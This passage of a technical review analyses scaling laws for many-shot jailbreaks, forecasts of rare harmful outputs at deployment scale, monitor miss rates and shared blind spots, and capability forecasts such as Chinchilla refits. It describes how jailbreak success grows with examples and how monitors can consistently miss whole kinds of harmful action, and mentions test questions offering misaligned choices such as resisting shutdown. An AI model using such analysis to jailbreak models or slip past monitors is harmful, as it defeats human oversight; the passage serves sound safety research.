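When an attacker repeats a request, its chance of success stays the same, and averaging over many requests produces a power law. That averaging cannot explain the power law in many-shot attacks, because each added example changes the probability of a harmful answer. The exponent therefore describes how fast the model picks up a pattern from its prompt (in-context learning). Anil and colleagues found similar curves on six sets of harmless questions, which supports this interpretation.

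They also propose a simplified mechanism, in which one part of the network averages information from all the examples. The variance of that average shrinks as 1/n, so the success probability approaches its limit at the same rate. This predicts an exponent of 1, but the measured slopes differ widely between data sets.

The number of examples in the prompt can affect the power law in the number of attempts. In *Video models are in-context learners*, Hochlehnert, Wiedemer and colleagues (2026) gave a video-generating model repeated attempts at a harmless recolouring task. The power law was steeper when the prompt contained more examples.

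### Likelihood and the rate of harmful answers

Anil and colleagues tested five models from 2023 (Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B) with prompts of up to 256 examples. They fitted the power law plus a constant described earlier to the negative log-likelihood of a harmful answer. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) also found a power law for Llama 3.1 8B with up to 48 examples.

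A smooth fall in negative log-likelihood can produce a sudden rise in harmful answers. Suppose the harmful answer is a single word, such as "yes" to a question about a malicious personality trait, and its negative log-likelihood is exactly 10/n, where n is the number of examples in the prompt.

| Examples n | Negative log-likelihood | Probability of the harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.005% |
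| 4 | 2.5 | 8% |
| 16 | 0.63 | 54% |
| 64 | 0.16 | 86% |
| 256 | 0.04 | 96% |

Real success rates rise in a similar way. When Anil and colleagues asked Claude 2.0 for deceptive content, the success rate was 0.4% with one to four examples, 1.2% with eight, 18% with 32 and 73% with 205. Someone who measured only the success rate and stopped at eight examples would have concluded that the attack hardly worked, even though the likelihood was already changing.

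For long written answers, however, the likelihood of one fixed text is a poor guide to the success rate. On the same kinds of request, the negative log-likelihood was still around 400 with 64 examples, which gives that exact text a probability of about 10^(−174). Yet 37% of the answers about deception were harmful. Most of the 400 comes from the many ways to word an answer, and a harmful answer in any wording counts as a success.

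In Ackerman and Panickssery's results, the two measures are only loosely connected. On a data set of insulting replies, the negative log-likelihood per token (a word or part of a word) fell by at most 3% with each doubling of the examples, or about 15% between one example and 48. The share of insulting replies rose from 2% with no examples to 42% with four and about 96% with 48. They also tested a set of harmful requests, with a filter that removes the markers separating the speakers' turns. The likelihood curve was steeper there than for the insults, but at most 1% of answers were harmful with 48 examples. So when two data sets differ, the one with the steeper slope is not necessarily the one where the attack succeeds more often.

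### Short ranges and few points

The context window, the amount of text a model can read at once, limits the number of examples. Llama 2's window was 4,096 tokens. Ackerman and Panickssery used one to 48 examples, a range of 1.7 orders of magnitude. The vertical range can be much smaller. On the malicious requests, Anil and colleagues' values lie roughly between 400 and 560, so the curve falls by less than a third from one example to 64. Many formulas would look straight over such a small drop.

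The points on the curve also share data. A model reading a prompt of 128 examples gives a likelihood for each of the 128 answers in turn, so one prompt supplies a value for every point. Anil and colleagues cut their prompts as overlapping slices from one shuffled list. With this method, 512 prompts of 128 examples would contain only 639 different examples, enough for about five prompts without overlap. They chose the overlap to reduce random differences between points, but it also makes the curve look smoother than independent samples would.

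Recent work still fits power laws to very few points. Hochlehnert and colleagues mostly used up to five examples. For their recolouring task, they report an R² of 0.86 and a significance test against a flat line. The test can show that extra examples help, but not that the improvement follows a power law. On some tasks, the error fell until the second or third example and then rose.

Newer language models can show non-monotonic curves too. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured success rates on Llama and Qwen models at up to 128,000 tokens. The rates often rose, dipped and rose again, and they followed the length of the prompt more closely than the number of examples. A power law in n can only rise or only fall, so it cannot describe such a curve. Because adding examples normally lengthens the prompt, an ordinary many-shot experiment cannot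 separate the effect of length from the effect of the number of examples.

### Does training change only the intercept?

The most influential conclusion from these fits is that training a model to be harmless only delays a many-shot attack, because a long enough prompt would still succeed. Anil and colleagues reached it by tracking the curve while they trained models, first with standard methods and then with many-shot prompts that ended in a harmless answer. Training raised the intercept, so a harmful answer became less likely with no examples or only a few, but it did not flatten the slope.

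The targeted training used prompts with up to ten examples, and the tests used up to 30. The conclusion about arbitrarily long prompts therefore rests on tests that reach only three times the training maximum. The harmful-answer values during supervised training lie roughly between 250 and 310, so the slopes are small and have to be measured very precisely.

Suppose there is no offset and b is either 0.05 or 0.04. After 30 examples, the two curves differ by only 3.5%. But halving the negative log-likelihood takes about a million examples if b = 0.05 and 34 million if b = 0.04. The value of b also determines how much a higher intercept helps the defender. Raising the whole curve by 10% multiplies the number of examples an attacker needs by 6.7 if b = 0.05, but only by 1.2 if b = 0.5. If b is as small as 0.05, training that changes only the intercept could be a good defence for any existing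 context window.

An offset flattens the line on a log-log plot, which makes the slope harder to interpret. For long answers, the offset may be most of the measured value, because examples cannot remove the ordinary unpredictability of wording. In the hypothetical case below, training halves the exponent of the part of the measured value that examples can change.

| | Formula | 1 example | 64 examples | Slope of a straight log-log line |
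|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100·n^(−0.5) + 400 | 500 | 413 | −0.046 |
| After training | 150·n^(−0.25) + 400 | 550 | 453 | −0.047 |

A straight line through these values would suggest that training raised the intercept by a tenth and left the slope unchanged. Anil and colleagues include the offset in their formula and report no significant shift in it during training. But estimating the offset from such a short range leaves the exponent uncertain. For example, 100·n^(−0.5) + 400 and 143·n^(−0.25) + 357 differ by less than 2% between one and 30 examples.

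They infer from larger fitted exponents that larger models learn faster from examples, so this finding also depends on the choice of formula. On two sets of harmless questions, they got an accurate fit with a formula that gives models of every size the same exponent and changes only the offset.

Ackerman and Panickssery reached the opposite conclusion about training. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 conversations, including both many-shot prompts with appropriate final answers and ordinary exchanges. On the insults, the slope went from −0.013 ± 0.001 per doubling to 0.001 ± 0.001, and the share of insulting replies at 48 examples fell from about 96% to at most 3%. The slope was also flat or slightly positive on two sets of harmful requests not used in training, but it remained negative on a third, at −0.011 ± 0.002.

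Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference between their result and that of Anil and colleagues mainly to training on prompts in more varied formats. The number of examples may also explain it. They trained on prompts with up to 49 or 65 examples, depending on the data set, and tested with at most 48, whereas Anil and colleagues tested beyond the lengths used in training. Ackerman and Panickssery's result shows that training can flatten the slope within the lengths it covers, but not that the slope stays flat for prompts with hundreds of examples.

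They do make one forecast at that length. For the data set whose slope remained negative, they estimate that harmful answers would return at about 256 examples, by extending the curve from the last measured point. Extending the fitted line from its intercept instead gives about 550, with a range of roughly 200 to 2,200 from uncertainty in the slope alone. They say the necessary prompt, about 32,000 tokens, is four times too long for the model. But Llama 3.1 accepts 128,000 tokens, and Kim and colleagues tested models from that family at this length, so an experiment could check the forecast.

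In a forum discussion of the paper by Hughes and colleagues, one commenter noted some evidence that circuit breaking, a defence that disrupts harmful processing inside the model, slightly changes the exponent for repeated attempts. That exponent depends on how difficulty varies between requests, so this evidence does not show whether circuit breaking would also slow learning from examples.

### Bayesian scaling laws

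Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, propose a different formula. They treat the model as if it were working out which task the prompt illustrates. Before any examples, it gives the harmful pattern a prior probability ρ₊ and the alternative a prior probability ρ₋. Each example then shifts the odds by Bayes' theorem. If a harmful example has probability P₊ under the harmful pattern and P₋ under the alternative, the expected probability of the next harmful answer after n examples is

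[ρ₊·P₊^(cn+1) + ρ₋·P₋^(cn+1)] / [ρ₊·P₊^(cn) + ρ₋·P₋^(cn)]

The coefficient c allows an example to count for more or less than one full update. The probability starts near P₋ if the prior for the harmful pattern is small, rises quickly once the odds become even, and levels off at P₊.

The Bayesian formula gives a much less favourable forecast for defences that change only the starting point. Suppose each example doubles the odds of the harmful pattern, and those odds start at one in a thousand. They become even after about ten examples. If training lowers the starting odds to one in a million, this takes about 20. Lowering the prior by a given factor therefore adds a fixed number of examples, whereas raising the intercept of a power law multiplies the number needed.

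Arora and colleagues first compared the formulas on small models they trained on artificial text from five known sources. The errors are expressed as fractions of the average probability. The bounded power law, which Anil and colleagues had also tried, replaces n^(−b) with (1 + n/n_c)^(−b), so the curve is flat for small n.

| Formula | Parameters | Error when fitted to the whole curve | Error when forecasting from the first 5% of points |
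|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 16 | 0.028 | 0.049 |
| Power law plus constant | 15 | 0.027 | 0.062 |
| Logistic curve in log n | 20 | 0.027 | 0.081 |
| Bounded power law | 20 | 0.027 | 0.114 |
| Bayesian, with all probabilities free | 31 | 0.027 | 0.182 |

The formulas fit the whole curve almost equally well, but their forecasting errors differ by a factor of nearly four. The most flexible Bayesian version had one of the best fits but by far the worst forecasts.

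The evidence from real models is weaker. Across seven instruction-tuned models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, the average errors in fitting the observed curves were 0.160 for the logistic curve, 0.163 for the Bayesian formula, 0.164 for the bounded power law and 0.168 for the ordinary power law. Most differences were not statistically significant. Because these are fitting errors, they do not show that the Bayesian formula also forecasts better on real models. Arora and colleagues also left out the last tenth of each context window because many models deteriorated there, although a forecast would matter for very long prompts.

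They argue that Anil and colleagues' simplified mechanism must be wrong, because curves that level off at both ends fit better. This argument is less convincing because the differences in fit are small on real models. They do not claim to have proved that language models learn in a Bayesian way.

Their comparison of Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning supports part of the intercept argument. In the fitted formula, tuning lowered the prior for harmful behaviour, but enough examples still overcame it. Their artificial models gave more mixed evidence. Small amounts of fine-tuning mainly changed the prior, while a method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs also changed the probabilities within each task.

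*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) modifies the Bayesian account so that each new example adds less evidence than the last. The log odds of the unwanted answer are s + g·n^(1−d), where n is the number of examples, s is the starting value, g sets how fast the log odds rise, and d is the discount. With s = −6, g = 1.5 and d = 0.5, the probability of the unwanted answer is 1% with one example, 5% with four, 50% with 16 and 99.8% with 64. Lowering s to −9 raises the number of examples needed to reach 50% from 16 to 36.

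*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) derives the growth as n^(1−d) by assuming that training loss follows a power law plus a constant and adding up the reductions in loss. The resulting curve differs from the power law that Anil and colleagues fitted because, once the unwanted answer is likely, its negative log-likelihood falls approximately as e^(−s − g·n^(1−d)), which is faster than any power of n.

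Bigelow and colleagues tested their predictions for Llama 3.1 8B on five sets of personality questions, with up to 128 examples in the prompt. They left some strengths of activation steering (adding a vector to the model's internal state) out of the fit, and their predictions for those strengths correlated at 0.98 with the measured probabilities. This does not test whether a fit to short prompts can predict the effect of longer ones.

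They also fitted averages over many questions, so the power law could have another explanation. If the negative log-likelihood fell exponentially for each question, but at very different rates, the average could still follow a power law, just as averaging over requests produces one in repeated attempts. Separate curves for each question would help distinguish this from a power law in the learning itself.

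## Rare failures at deployment scale and misses by monitors

A developer who has tested a model on 1,000 queries may need to know about the worst of the million queries that users will send. Jones and colleagues forecast rare failures by measuring how close each test query comes to causing one, then extrapolating the trend among the queries that come closest. Monitors, which check a model's actions for signs of harm, can stop some failures. But a monitor's misses may also be too rare to show up in a test.

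### Three types of extreme

Extreme value theory studies the largest values in a sample. Its central theorem concerns the maximum of n independent draws from one distribution. If this maximum, suitably shifted and rescaled, approaches a limiting distribution as n grows, that distribution must be one of three types. Power-law tails lead to the Fréchet type. The exponential, normal and log-normal distributions lead to the Gumbel type. Most distributions with an upper bound, such as the uniform, lead to the reversed Weibull type.

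A related theorem describes values above a high threshold. Their excess over the threshold approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution, the family that Reich and Porter fitted to terrorist attacks. The chance that the excess is larger than x is (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ), where σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. A positive ξ gives a power-law tail, and a negative ξ gives an upper limit. As ξ approaches zero, the formula becomes e^(−x/σ), which corresponds to the Gumbel type. The theorem holds in the limit of very high thresholds, so the top few scores in a test of 1,000 queries may not follow the formula.

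### From scores to a forecast

Jones and colleagues define a query's elicitation probability, p, as the chance that a single output shows the unwanted behaviour. They convert p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p but has no upper or lower limit. The score is −2.6 when p is one in a million and 0.4 when p is 50%.

They assume that the scores have a tail of the Gumbel type and that it is already nearly straight within the test data. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, then

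log S(ψ) = sψ + t

for high scores, where s is negative. The ten highest scores in the test determine s and t. The highest of m scores gets an estimated S of about 1/m, the next 2/m, and so on, and least squares finds the line through the ten points.

For a deployment of n queries, the forecast is the score Q that one query in n exceeds. Setting S(Q) = 1/n gives −log n = sQ + t, so

Q = −(log n + t)/s

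The paper prints this formula with a minus sign before t, but the line above it implies a plus sign. The paper's appendix also implies a plus, since a Gumbel distribution with location μ and scale β has s = −1/β and t = μ/β, which gives Q = μ + β·log n. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) also uses the plus sign. Converting Q back to a probability gives −log p = e^(t/s)·n^(1/s), a power law with exponent b = −1/s.

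Suppose the worst of 1,000 test queries has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the tenth worst has one in a billion. From the tenth worst to the worst, −log p falls by a third, from 20.7 to 13.8. The straight line implies that it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries. The forecast for the worst query is then 0.01% among 10,000 queries, 0.2% among 100,000 and 1.7% among a million. With the sign as printed, the forecast for a million would be 99.8%. It would also be 99.4% for the 1,000 queries already tested, so anyone who used the formula would probably notice the mistake.

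The forecast of 1.7% is a central estimate, not an upper limit. Even if it is exactly right, there is a 63% chance that at least one of the million queries exceeds it. The many less dangerous queries also add to the risk, so the chance that at least one of the million outputs is harmful is about 12% in this example, although the worst query is expected to cause harm less than 2% of the time.

### How accurate the forecasts were

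For each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals or biological agents, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries. They split these into test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000, and made forecasts for four models. In most experiments, p was the probability that the model would output one fixed harmful sentence, or a keyword in it. These probabilities came directly from the model, without sampling, as in the many-shot experiments.

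They compared their method with a log-normal fit, which uses the mean and standard deviation of all the test scores instead of only the ten highest. The table shows the average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Straight tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst query, harmful sentence | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a risk threshold, harmful keyword | 0.8 | 3.7 |
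| Chance of at least one harmful sentence | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Worst system prompt, multiple-choice questions | 0.06 | 0.12 |

The questions in the last row gave the model a choice between an acceptable action and a misaligned one, such as resisting shutdown. The errors in that row are small partly because the probabilities were much larger, which leaves less room for error on a logarithmic scale.

When Jones and colleagues forecast the worst of 90,000 misuse queries from 900, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the settings for the harmful sentence, 72% were. Since the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. A developer would usually prefer an overestimate, but the straight-tail method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases and the log-normal in 72%.

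A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku measured p by sampling outputs, usually 100 per query, and counting those that contained the keyword. This measure is closer to actual harm than the probability of one sentence. The average error for the worst query was 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for assuming that deployment would be no worse than the test. But with 100 outputs, the smallest non-zero estimate is 1%, so the experiment covered behaviour that was already fairly common. The largest deployment sets had 10,000 queries.

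### What ten scores can determine

Ten scores give only a rough estimate of the tail's slope. Even if the tail is exactly straight, the best unbiased estimate has a standard error of a third of the slope. In the example, if the value at 1,000 queries stays fixed, changing the curve exponent by a third in either direction moves the forecast for a million queries from 1.7% to 0.2% or 6.5%.

Jones and colleagues' own results show how much the choice of test queries affects forecasts. When they forecast the share of queries above a threshold, averaging the forecasts from many test sets cut the error from 0.80 to 0.38 orders of magnitude. A developer with only one test set cannot average out this noise.

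Schwarzer and Niekum proved that the method is also biased upward. The top scores in a random sample tend to be further out in the tail than the positions the method assigns them. Regressing log S on the scores, instead of the scores on log S, raises the forecast further. If the tail is perfectly straight, using 1,000 queries to forecast the worst score among 100,000 gives, on average, the expected worst score among 460,000. A forecast for a billion queries would match the expected worst score among about 86 billion.

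This bias helps explain why Jones and colleagues overestimated the risk more often than they underestimated it. It isn't a dependable safety margin, because it varies with the number of scores used and the size of the extrapolation, and other errors can outweigh it. Schwarzer and Niekum give corrections that remove the bias exactly for a straight tail, but the random error remains.

### The assumed shape of the tail

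Jones and colleagues justify assuming the Gumbel type by analogy with training. A model's loss tends to follow a power law in the amount of optimisation, and drawing more queries to find the worst one is also a kind of optimisation. The analogy makes the assumption plausible but does not show that the tail is straight at the sizes they tested.

The four tails below exactly match the example's two test results, one in a billion at 100 queries and one in a million at 1,000 queries.

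| Tail of the scores | Forecast, worst of 10,000 | Forecast, worst of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit (ξ = −0.2) | 0.002% | 0.03% |
| Normal distribution | 0.005% | 0.3% |
| Straight line (ξ = 0) | 0.01% | 1.7% |
| Power law (ξ = 0.2) | 0.07% | 59% |

The normal distribution belongs to the Gumbel type, but its forecast for a million queries is only a fifth of the straight-line forecast because its tail still bends appreciably at these sizes. With ten scores above the threshold, the standard error of a fitted ξ is roughly 0.3, so the data could not distinguish any of these tails. As in the terrorism study, the choice of tail model can matter more than the uncertainty within any one model.

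Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The score was the probability that the response would begin with an offensive word. They forecast the worst case from 44 prompts for eleven models, and the typical forecast was too low at some deployment sizes for every model. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was worst, the true probability ranged from 5 times the forecast for Gemma 3 1B to 246 times for Gemma 3 27B, but the errors showed no consistent trend with model size.

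The error can also change direction as the test grows. In another experiment with a similar score on Qwen3-0.6B, Schwarzer and Niekum kept the deployment set ten times as large as the test set. The average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts and too high with 25,000. They suspect that the scores approach an upper limit beyond the range of the test, though their checks did not confirm this. Whatever the cause, one successful back-test would not show that the method works at a different scale.

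### Queries that the test does not contain

A rare kind of query can make the forecast wrong even if the ordinary queries have a perfectly straight tail. Suppose one query in 10,000 is far more dangerous than the rest. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none of these, while a deployment of a million will contain about 100. In general, if a share ε of queries is of the rare kind, the chance that a test of m queries contains none of them and a deployment of n queries contains at least one is about e^(−mε)·(1 − e^(−nε)).

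The ten highest scores then describe only the ordinary queries. They would look the same if the missing kind did not exist, so no formula can detect it from them. Jones and colleagues' tests may have been less exposed to this problem than a real deployment, because one model wrote all the queries on each topic from the same instructions.

Their method also assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Schwarzer and Niekum broke this assumption in a harmless game in which a model must keep a password secret. When the test contained only the mildest kind of prompt and deployment contained the others, the typical forecast error rose from about 1.8 to 3.7 orders of magnitude. The forecast was too low in 67 of 70 cases.

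Much smaller changes, such as rewording a request, can matter too. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal et al., 2026) used a language model to reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to make harmful answers more likely. For one request to Phi-4, an open model from Microsoft, the estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from five in a trillion to 0.15% with the most dangerous wording. A test set with only one wording per request would miss such differences.

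Angell and colleagues also used 30% of the queries in this collection to predict the worst query in the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. But the second group was only 2.3 times as large as the first, and because the split was random, different wordings of the same request would have fallen in both. The result supports predictions for more queries of the same sort, but not for new requests or for a thousand times as many queries.

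Real users also adapt, whereas Jones and colleagues model attackers who draw queries at random and do not learn from the results. An attacker who learns which queries come closest to working can concentrate on similar ones, so a thousand adaptive queries may be more dangerous than a thousand random ones. Jones and colleagues suggest testing on historical queries and updating the forecast during deployment. That would help with gradual changes, but a new kind of query could still cause harm before the forecast is updated to include it.

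Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its tail becomes easier to forecast. In the password game, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. But in their first runs on real prompts, the forecasts improved while the model's replies collapsed, mostly into strings of asterisks, so a more accurate forecast is not enough to show that such training worked. A gentler version of the training improved the forecast for 33 of 40 held-out sets of prompts and left the replies normal.

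### Measuring rare outputs directly

A developer can avoid some extrapolation by measuring small probabilities more efficiently. Importance sampling draws outputs from a modified copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often. The developer then weights each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. If the copy produces an answer 1,000 times as often as the original, that answer gets a weight of 1/1,000.

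Angell and colleagues used this method to match estimates from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer outputs. They could check the method only where plain sampling also worked, with 10,000 outputs per query. An estimate such as five in a trillion is far below the range they could check, so its accuracy depends on the modified copy producing all the important kinds of harmful answer.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2025) studied a related problem, the chance that a random input makes a small model produce a particular output. Importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolating from a distribution fitted to the model's internal scores, and both were better than plain sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) aims to estimate probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion by breaking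 them into stages. For example, a one-in-a-million event can be split into six successive stages with a 10% chance each, which is common enough to measure.

These methods reduce the error in p, but they still need a representative set of queries. Schwarzer and Niekum study extrapolation because deliberately producing many severe failures may be dangerous, even in a test.

### What zero misses show

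A monitor is a program, often another language model, that examines a model's actions and flags those that look harmful. Its miss rate is the share of harmful actions that it fails to flag. In the earlier example, a billion queries would produce about 130 harmful outputs on average, and a monitor with a miss rate of 10% would miss about 13 of them. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute, found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

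Suppose a monitor catches all n harmful actions in a test. If its true miss rate is q, the chance of this result is (1−q)^n. The 95% upper limit on q is the value that makes this chance 5%. This limit is about 3/n, because −ln 0.05 ≈ 3. After 100 actions without a miss, the miss rate could still be 3%, and after 1,000 it could be 0.3%. A monitor that passed the larger test could miss 3,000 of a million harmful actions. Showing that the miss rate is below one in a million would take a test of about three million harmful actions without a miss.

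A single miss raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n. At 99% confidence, the limit after zero misses is 4.6/n.

These limits assume that the test actions are independent and representative of those in deployment. A test of 1,000 actions might consist of 50 scenarios with 20 small variations each. If the monitor gives the same verdict on every variation of a scenario, the test contains only 50 independent results, and the upper limit after zero misses is 6% instead of 0.3%.

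### Shared blind spots

If a harmful plan takes ten actions and a monitor has an independent 10% chance of missing each one, the chance that it misses all ten is one in ten billion. But a monitor could also average a 10% miss rate by always missing one of ten equally common kinds of action and always catching the rest. If all ten actions are of the same kind, the chance that this monitor misses them all is 10%, and adding more actions of that kind does not reduce it.

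Real monitors may fall between these cases, with a miss rate q that varies from one kind of action to another. The chance that all N similar actions escape is then the average of q^N over the kinds. The same mixture of exponentials produces a power law in repeated jailbreak attempts, except that here the chance of being caught replaces the chance of success. In each hypothetical case below, the average miss rate for a single action is 10%.

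| Similar actions N | Same miss rate for every kind | Mild variation, Beta(1, 9) | Strong variation, Beta(0.1, 0.9) | One kind in ten always missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% | 5.5% | 10% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 92,000 | 1.3% | 10% |
| 100 | 1 in 10^100 | 1 in 4 trillion | 0.17% | 10% |

For large N, the chance of escape falls as N^(−9) when variation is mild and as N^(−0.9) when it is strong. Both are power laws, but only the second falls slowly enough to cause much concern here. The exponent depends on how many kinds of action the monitor misses almost every time, and the average miss rate does not measure that.

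A test with one action of each kind measures only the average miss rate, so it cannot distinguish these cases. Testing each kind twice helps. Among 100 kinds, the monitor would on average miss both actions for 1 kind if its miss rate is constant, about 2 if the rate varies mildly, 5 or 6 if it varies strongly, and 10 if one kind in ten is always missed.

The same problem arises when a developer combines two monitors. If each misses 1% of harmful actions and their misses are independent, both miss one action in 10,000. If their misses have a correlation of 0.1, both miss about one in 920. Testing each monitor separately would not reveal the correlation, however many tests the developer ran. To show with 95% confidence that the joint miss rate is no higher than one in 10,000, the developer would have to run both monitors on the same set of about 30,000 independent harmful actions without a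 joint miss.

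## Forecasts of AI capabilities

Earlier sections covered how an existing model behaves over more attempts, examples or queries. Researchers predict what future models will be able to do by extending two other kinds of trend. One is a power law in compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The other tracks a measure of ability over time.

A power law in compute becomes an exponential in time if compute grows exponentially. Suppose the part of a model's loss that training can remove is A·C^(−b), where C is the compute, and that C grows by a factor g every year. After t years the removable loss is A·C₀^(−b)·g^(−bt), where C₀ is the initial compute, so it falls exponentially at a rate of b·ln g per year. With b = 0.18 and compute quadrupling every year, 29% of the removable loss is left after five years. This rises to 37% if compute only triples every year, to 35% if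 b is 0.15 instead, and to 44% with both changes.

A trend in calendar time measures only the product of two rates, the growth of compute over time and the improvement in capability with compute. It could fit well for years and then bend because developers stopped increasing their budgets, even if the power law in compute still held. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis (2026)* describes how Epoch AI, a research institute, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, track the components separately. These include compute, benchmark scores and algorithmic efficiency, the capability developers get from each unit of compute.

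### The Chinchilla fit and its error bars

The best-known power law in compute comes from Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained over 400 language models in 2022. They wanted to know how to divide a compute budget between a larger model and more training text. One of their three methods fitted the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), D is the number of tokens in the training text, and E is a floor. Compute is roughly proportional to N·D. Minimising L for a fixed N·D gives a best model size that grows as C^a, with a = β/(α+β). If a is 0.5, model size and training text should grow at the same rate. Hoffmann and colleagues then trained a model called Chinchilla according to their results, and the formula took its name.

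For this method they reported a value of a between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues tried to reproduce that interval in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). They recovered 240 of the training runs from a published figure, reading model size and compute from each point's position and loss from its colour. The ± values below are standard errors from 4,000 bootstrap refits.

| | Reported in 2022 | Refit by Besiroglu and colleagues |
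|---|---|---|
| Floor E | 1.69 | 1.82 ± 0.03 |
| α (model size) | 0.339 | 0.348 ± 0.02 |
| β (training text) | 0.285 | 0.366 ± 0.02 |
| a | 0.454 | 0.513 ± 0.018 |
| Best number of tokens per parameter | about 70 | about 20 |

Their 80% interval for a was about 0.05 wide, 50 times the reported width. Intervals shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so an interval 50 times narrower would need 2,500 times as many runs, or 600,000. Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500.

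This happened because Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up, which made the result so small that the fitting program stopped before it reached the best fit. The program also stopped early in the bootstrap refits, so the parameters hardly moved from their starting values and every refit gave nearly the same answer. One of the original paper's lead authors confirmed this after Besiroglu and colleagues published their first version.

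Rounding also made the published fit worse. The 2022 paper printed β as 0.28, while comments in its source file gave 0.2849. With 100 billion training tokens, that difference inflates the data term by about 13%. On the recovered data, the log-likelihood was 562 with the rounded parameters, 838 with the unrounded ones and 880 with the refit. Rounding therefore explains most of the poor fit visible on a plot, but the remaining gap of 42 is far too large to be chance.

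Reading losses from colours adds noise, which could have widened the interval. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, avoided this noise by decoding 115 runs from the drawing instructions stored in the figure's file. Their central estimate was about 0.50, and their interval was about 0.045 wide, compared with the reported width of 0.001. They also reproduced a very narrow interval by starting every bootstrap refit from the solution already found. A single starting point does not always make the interval too narrow, since Besiroglu and colleagues also used no grid of starting points in their bootstrap and still got a wide interval. It does so when the fitting program stops before it has moved far enough from that point.

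The main conclusion of the 2022 Chinchilla paper still holds, because the refitted exponent of about 0.5 agrees with the paper's other two methods and with the 20 tokens per parameter used to train Chinchilla. Forecasts of the loss also depend on the other parameters. For example, enough compute would bring the loss down to 1.75 if the floor is 1.69, as the paper reported, but not if it is 1.82, as the refit estimated.

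### Curves that fit almost equally well

Quite different parameters may fit the same data almost as well as the best ones. As with the offset in the many-shot fits, a lower floor can nearly make up for a smaller exponent over the measured range. The two hypothetical curves below show how this affects a forecast.

| Compute (relative) | 1.8 + x^(−0.3) | 1.7 + 1.085·x^(−0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.800 | 2.785 |
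| 10 | 2.301 | 2.310 |
| 100 | 2.051 | 2.043 |
| 30,000 | 1.845 | 1.782 |

The curves differ by at most 0.6% up to a compute of 100, and by only 3.5% at 30,000. However, the second curve reaches a loss of 1.845 at a compute of about 3,100, so the two forecasts of the compute needed to reach that loss differ tenfold.

Mlodozeniec and Frei developed a way to find all such alternatives in *Ambiguous Fits* (2026). The usual procedure runs local searches from a grid of starting parameter values and keeps the best result, but a better one may exist. Their algorithm divides the parameter space into boxes and calculates the smallest error that any curve in each box could have. It discards boxes that cannot contain a better curve than the best found so far and divides the others further, until it can prove how close its best curve is to the optimum. A variant finds the highest and lowest forecasts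 among all curves whose fitting error is within a chosen margin of the optimum.

Two curves fit one artificial data set with errors within 1% of the optimum. At 300 times the range of the data, their estimates of the compute needed for a given loss differed by a factor of 74.6. If compute quadrupled every year, the forecast dates for reaching that loss would differ by about three years.

A 1% margin is strict. In an ordinary least-squares fit to 50 points with normal errors, a 1% larger sum of squares lowers the log-likelihood by only 0.25, whereas a standard 95% interval for one parameter allows a drop of 1.9. The curves consistent with the data would therefore spread more widely than those within the margin.

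Mlodozeniec and Frei also examined four real sets of training runs, including the one Besiroglu and colleagues had recovered. Among curves that fitted at least as well as the usual procedure's answer, estimates of compute differed by factors of 14 to 146. Part of this spread came from poor searching, since the usual procedure's fitting errors were 2% to 180% above the minimum. For the Llama 3 runs, a grid of 32 starting points gave a better fit than one of 3,125. A better search would narrow these ranges, but the artificial example shows that it would not necessarily remove the ambiguity.

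### From loss to scores and risks

Most people who need a forecast want to know whether a model will pass an exam, finish a task or resist an attack, rather than what its loss will be. Most measures of these outcomes have a maximum. Forecasters often handle this with the logit, ln[p/(1−p)], which converts a share p between 0 and 1 into a number that can take any value. A straight line in logits becomes a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, when converted back to shares.

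Suppose a model's logit on a benchmark rises by one every year, taking its score from 27% to 50% to 73% in successive years. A straight line through those three scores predicts 96% a year later and an impossible 119% the year after. The sigmoid gives 88% and 95%. Measured by the score, progress seems to speed up early on and slow down near the top, although the logit rises at a constant rate.

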